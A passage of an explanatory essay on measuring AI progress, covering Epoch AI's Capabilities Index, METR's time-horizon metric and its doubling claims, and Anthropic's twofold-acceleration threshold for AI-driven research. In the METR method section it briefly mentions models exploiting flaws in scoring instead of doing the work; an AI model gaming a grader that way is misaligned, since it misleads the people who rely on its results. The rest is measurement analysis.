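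The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, and the scores never fit perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one.

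### The two anchors

As with Arena's ratings, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any expected score. Doubling them all and halving every slope doesn't change the expected scores either. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose both.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It calls this choice arbitrary and says it may revisit it. *A Rosetta Stone* instead set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97. GPT-5's score is therefore 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the index, but 1.46 or 1.35 times in the paper, depending on the version.

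On November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 169, a ratio of 1.03. If the scale's zero were set at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, the scores would be 44 and 39 and the ratio 1.13. If it were set at 168, the ratio would be 6. These ratios depend on where the zero is placed, so none of them measures how many times more capable Fable 5.2 is.

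Changing the scale's anchors does not change the ratio between two score differences. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the later gain was 1.2 times the earlier one. The best models improve by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so Fable 5.2's lead of 5 points equals a little over four months of progress.

The lead is uncertain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. That is three points below its November score, a difference of more than half the gap between the two models. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the others' scores. It may also have added new results for GPT-6 Astra.

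The published intervals are wider still. In a table from the summer of 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, with a 90% interval from 158.2 to 169.2. But all recent models probably share some of this uncertainty. Their intervals typically extend about 3 points below the score and 6 to 9 points above it. The upper part is longer for stronger models, as we would expect if the main uncertainty were how far to stretch the top of the scale. If so, two models' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly clear.

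The differences also depend on the choice of curve. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from the logistic function. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as a gain of 1 unit, and going from 73% to 96% counts as 2.2. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal.

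The logistic curve fits the data no better than a straight line. In *A Rosetta Stone*, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. According to the essay, this matters little for the broad picture, since the curve changes the size of individual steps but not the general shape of the trend. But the choice of curve does affect claims that one release was a bigger step than another, such as the 1.2 above.

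### Converting points back into scores

A score of 174 means little until it is converted into expected results on particular tests. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's, and the last two use the same formula with the November scores.

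| Index score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

A 5-point gain on the index, from 145 to 150, adds 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. The same gain from 169 to 174 adds 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 0.5 on ARC-AGI.

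A five-point gain on the index always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^(5α). That factor is 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI, so even the multiplier for odds depends on the benchmark.

The slope also shows how long a test stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

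*A Rosetta Stone* also converts capability into METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. It fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while most single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62%. Because the conversion uses a logarithm, a fixed number of index points multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. When the index was new, Epoch AI estimated that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Fable 5.2's lead would mean tasks twice as long, but the estimate comes from much weaker models.

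The paper derives another multiplier from training computation, which has a true zero. It measured how much capability rises with computation within families of Meta's Llama models trained with the same method. It attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods, and concluded that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate is fragile because it rests on three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the overall range is 1 to 50.

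These conversions don't measure how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from inside Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### One ability or several

Giving each model a single number assumes that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is roughly true of AI models. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

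Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children get older.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used *principal component analysis* to look for further abilities. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability would. The second gave positive weights to tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness"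 because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

This second dimension barely stood out from what random data would produce. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike, and the general ability more important, than they are. But the pattern fits what is known of Anthropic's priorities, and it also appears in individual scores. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

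The same split affects which model leads. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra trailed 164 to 167, but its 170 in mathematics was a record.

The general ability may be a single underlying skill that improves everything at once, or it may reflect separate skills that rise together only because developers invest in all of them. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but it takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the skills are separate, a developer could stop investing in one of them and keep raising its index score even though that skill was no longer improving.

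A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single score can rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other. Researchers who rebuilt the index in the summer of 2026 therefore gave each test-taker scores for four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. They also added nine levels of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts.

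By one estimate, the best models had passed every human level in scientific knowledge, though the tests behind that result mostly reward broad recall. In agentic work, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not human experts.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale. But only 6% of the cells in its table contained a score, and separate runs at first produced different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the researchers had to assume in advance that, for example, an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. Measuring several abilities is more realistic, but there are barely enough scores to estimate them.

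### Faulty tests and unpublished scores

Flaws in the benchmarks carry over to the index, as *A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges. The index's formula assumes that a good enough model gets 100%, even on a test with faulty questions. If 5% of the answers in a test's key were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. On a test with a slope of 1, the formula would place that model 2.9 units above the test's difficulty, however far above it the model really was.

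The index is also weak at the top of its scale, because few models have done well on the newest and hardest tests. Most scores on those tests lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in capability hardly changes the score. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for these tests are probably too high.

The formula also ignores missing scores, so a developer that publishes only its model's best results would raise the model's position. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune their models more to particular benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and therefore part of the gap between Chinese and American models.

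*A Rosetta Stone* tested for this kind of bias. It estimated models' capabilities once from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score, and again from ten on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference may be chance. The division is also crude, because a developer can publish a score on a test without having trained for it. A very large bias is therefore unlikely, but a bias equal to a few months of progress remains possible.

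### Looking for an acceleration

The *slope ratio* is the recent rate of improvement on an aggregate divided by the earlier rate. Like other ratios of differences, it doesn't depend on the anchors. (Anthropic calculates a slope ratio on a private version of the index.)

*A Rosetta Stone* tested whether the method could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. It simulated histories in which models improved at a constant rate until a chosen date and twice as fast afterward, while benchmarks grew harder at a steady rate. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimated capabilities from the resulting scores alone, fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

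With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Detection time depended more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

The method also often raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of artificial histories that had none. This rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the settings. If a real doubling has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and the method never misses one, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. The paper therefore recommends using the method, together with other evidence, to decide what to investigate.

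On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the paper's threshold of 2. Epoch AI later reported a similar ratio of 1.9 on a different scale, with about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. However, Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the earlier rate partly depends on them.

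Dividing the recent rate of 14 points a year by the 6 points a year gained by models that don't reason at length gives a larger ratio, 2.3. But this ratio compares two kinds of model over the same period, so it doesn't measure acceleration.

It is hard to tell how much of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the models and how much from the tests. Models that reason at length appeared late that year, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The fit estimates each slope separately, so steeper tests alone should not distort the index. But it also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve and measures the same ability. If the newer tests favour what reasoning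 models do best, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tests.

The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI checked for the acceleration in the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML. According to the essay, all but WeirdML accelerated around 2024. That fits the essay's explanation, since WeirdML is a single set of tasks that didn't change with the models. The result could also reflect a weakness of WeirdML, because its slope is so shallow that the score moves slowly and a change of pace is harder to see.

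The paper also recalculated the trend 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The average rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, so it doesn't depend on a few tests. This doesn't answer the essay's objection, because the random selections all came from the same collection, whose tests since 2024 are steeper.

The newest scores could suggest a second acceleration, but this depends on just two models. The best score rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 19 points a year, 1.4 times the rate of 14. A ratio calculated on the day of a new record is also likely to be high.

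## METR's time horizon and the doubling claim

METR avoids the arbitrary zero of Epoch AI's index by rating models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, or sometimes 80%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons are amounts of time, so "twice the horizon" is a meaningful multiplier. People often restate a doubled horizon as a claim that AI has become twice as good, which is harder to defend.

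### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's method starts with a set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each has self-contained instructions, and a program checks whether the result is right.

METR then finds out how long people take. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR had no usable timings for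 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model attempts every task about six to eight times and either passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the logistic curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's estimated difficulty. When a task is as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that one family can't dominate the result.

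The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For 80%, the fraction in the brackets is 1/4. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which produce these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
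| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A 50% chance on 12-hour tasks is an average, and the model's odds on any one task may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. The horizon therefore depends mainly on which kinds of task the suite includes at each length, and less on luck on individual attempts.

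### What "twice the horizon" means

The ratio of two time horizons would stay the same if the people who set the times were uniformly faster or slower. If METR had hired engineers who were twice as fast at every task, for example, every horizon would halve.

A model with twice the horizon doesn't solve twice as many tasks. If two models' curves have the same slope β, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 2^β, or 1.5 when β is 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed at 12-hour tasks 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with a 12-hour horizon. On tasks of about an hour, it would succeed 86% of the time instead of 80%. The gain is larger when the curve is steeper. At a β of 1, the success rate on 12-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 67%.

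Doubling the time horizon also does not double the degree of automation, according to *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) by Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors. Even if the stronger model needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

To fit its curve, METR also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the 26 models, and let the relation between human time and difficulty take whatever shape fitted best, provided that average difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. The relation was close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models.

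Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model whose horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little.

Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for the latest figures.

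Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a standard item response theory ability score for each model. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but give the wrong number of minutes for some models. If so, a "doubling" is a fixed increase on an interval scale, much like five points on Epoch AI's index, and doesn't mean that the better model has twice as much of anything.

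### One upgrade, several multipliers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 50% time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

A few weeks later, Alexander Barry of METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which recalculated the horizons in various reasonable ways. These are the results for Opus 4.6. Some of the entries marked "about" were calculated from Barry's percentage changes.

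| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method, after a correction in March | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| One steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
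| Allowing for errors, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The correction in the first row fixed a mistake in METR's software. Until March 3, 2026, the calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which made every model's curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

The second row leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models this changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%. If Opus 4.5's horizon changed as little as most models' do, the multiplier between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would fall from 2.4 to roughly 1.5. Almost all of the difference comes from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its attempts at them, and Opus 4.6 passed nearly all. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained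 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry took the result as an example of how much a handful of tasks can matter.

The third row deserves more weight than its position suggests. METR normally estimates a separate steepness for each model's curve. Barry found that using the same steepness for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation. Across the curves he tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

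The last two rows allow for the large errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. He thinks the correction could plausibly be anything from nothing to 60%.

The multiplier also depends on the success rate quoted. Suppose an older model has a 5-hour horizon at 50% but a steeper curve than Opus 4.6, with a β of 0.8. Its 80% horizon would be 53 minutes, so Opus 4.6's horizon would be 2.4 times as long at 50% but only 1.3 times as long at 80%. A buyer who needs reliable work should care more about the second figure. But Kwa warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

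### When the tasks run out

A time horizon has no upper limit, so it becomes erratic when the tasks are too easy for the best models, whereas a percentage score levels off near its maximum.

METR sets a model's time horizon at the task length where the model's success curve crosses 50%. Locating that point requires both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the suite has few longer tasks and none above 30 hours. The crossing point then depends on the steepness of the curve, which METR has to estimate mostly from shorter tasks.

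This explains why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in the table fell from 12 hours to 9 when Barry changed the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

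*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April 2026 that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It then stopped adding models to the chart. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among those without a published horizon.

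Any multiplier with Mythos Preview's time horizon as its numerator is therefore uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6, a weaker model, reached 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Comparisons between models are a little more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

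### Why the doubling time is more reliable

To calculate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without changing its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people who tried a task and failed. The analysis instead carried the uncertainty in human times through to its results. It also tried counting the failures, since someone who works for five hours without finishing shows that the task can take longer than that.

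Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A 2.3-fold error in the horizons is about 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it would shift the date at which models reach any given task length by about eight months. That is a small error in a trend that runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds or less, to models that can handle a day's work. Kwa likewise argues that whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds hardly affects the slope.

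The slope would be wrong if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Barry's analysis suggests the opposite error. Some tasks may rank among the longest in the suite because someone overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably overestimated on average. Most of them also have no human timings. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

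The period covered matters more than any of these corrections:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months | 3.6 times |
| Straight line through the January 2026 data | about 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

When METR (2026) combined the estimates from its January 2026 suite with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it again got a long-run doubling time of 196 days. The faster rates describe only the more recent models.

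Doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months can both be right for their own periods. The yearly growth they imply differs by a factor of about three, so a story that gives only one can mislead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, whose headline figure was seven months.

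The same progress can appear as exponential growth in METR's time horizon and as a steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At Epoch AI's early estimate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure can settle whether AI itself is "improving exponentially", because each one measures something related to capability and might distort it.

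Forecasts based on the trend also assume that it will continue. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The forecast allowed for slightly faster growth than the long-run trend. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra, who had since joined METR, called it much too conservative.

Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. One open question is whether the doublings will keep getting faster. According to Kwa, there is a good argument that they should, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But the data provide little evidence of how quickly they would speed up. In the AI Futures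 Project's forecasting model, changing that assumption moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

Kwa still stands by the long-run slope and the original paper's straight-line forecast, in which models reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the faster pace, they would reach it years earlier.

### What people read into the chart

The chart reached people far outside the field. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the trend with Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described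 the benchmark as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly.

News reports often leave out what is doubling. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured a doubling in the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. If a model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.6's, that doubling raises the success rate on a fixed set of tasks from 50% to 60%.

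METR's web page and Kwa's article correct several other misreadings. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A task also counts as long only if nobody could divide up the work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

METR bases its task lengths on people who don't know the project and are therefore more like new hires than experienced staff. METR thinks these lengths are probably too long for an expert who already knows the code, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace 8 hours of that expert's day.

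The horizon also does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR repeated the measurement in other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

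On some tasks, the time a task takes people barely predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found a weak relation for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. The method ranked the models sensibly, and a different curve gave similar rankings. The paper still treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the chosen tasks and people.

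A 50% success rate is also too low for much practical work. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, which Kwa estimates would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass 99% of the tasks, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

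Supporters of the chart often respond to complaints about METR's tasks by pointing out that other benchmarks show the same trend. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argued that those benchmarks share METR's faults. He said that many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on this kind of problem. Agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence for the trend if their errors all run in the same direction.

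METR accepts much of this criticism. Its own research found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Kwa also accepts that companies can train on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to design gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' ability. He defends the use of estimated times by arguing that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large timing errors hardly affect the trend. That is a good defence of the trend on METR's tasks, but it doesn't answer the objection that models may improve faster at work a program can check than at work it can't.

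### The November 2026 update

METR released new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and they state in the report's full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The report came two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up that company's research.

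On tasks that a program can check, the exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the year's progress had reached the top of the range that Cotra, in January, had thought likely. Two more doublings would bring models to Kwa's 167 hours in the first half of 2027 at the new pace, or in late 2027 at the old one, instead of in 2030.

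Part of the jump from Opus 4.6's 12 hours may come from the switch to a new task suite. The human times for the new long tasks are also estimates, and Barry's factor-of-4 errors were in estimates for much shorter work, so a horizon of "about a week" could plausibly be two days or several weeks.

Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

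Judgement is improving too. On the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, so the bar is presumably lower than what they would accept from a colleague. These grades have no units, so they can't produce a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work.

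Companies' own records suggest a similar gap. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with METR-style horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the METR-style horizon was 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, it was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies that OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time only on internal tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes.

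Naam, not METR, produced the 26.7-hour figure, by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons far beyond the range where METR could check the conversion. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in early 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 4.5 hours by September, which is 22 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could deliver, an objection Naam discusses. But a 22-fold gap is still large, and METR's cautions about clean tasks and missing context are reasons to expect some gap.

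Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is more damaging to the doubling claim than his other finding. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the kinds of tasks that employees assign may have changed as the models improved. But if the slower growth continues, the doubling time will turn out to depend on the kind of work, even though it barely changes when researchers recalculate it from METR's tasks.

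## Anthropic's slope ratio and its twofold threshold

METR's doubling time measures how fast AI is improving, but no rule requires a response if it gets shorter. Anthropic has published a similar measure and does have such a rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments for managing catastrophic risks, includes a *risk threshold* (a stated level of capability at which a developer requires further safeguards or review) for AI that speeds up AI research. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic summarized this threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. The card also introduced a measure of how much Anthropic's own progress had sped up, which gave results between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on the method. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

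### What counts as crossing

Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, before progress becomes extremely fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes. As Anthropic stated it in September, there are two ways to cross the threshold. A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

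Anthropic doesn't count acceleration that comes from a laboratory hiring more people or buying more computing power. It also doesn't treat twice as many staff, or staff who each write twice as much code, as twice the progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic uses overall acceleration only to rule the threshold out, reasoning that AI cannot be speeding up progress if progress has not sped up. Because an observed speedup could have other causes, someone still has to find out what produced it.

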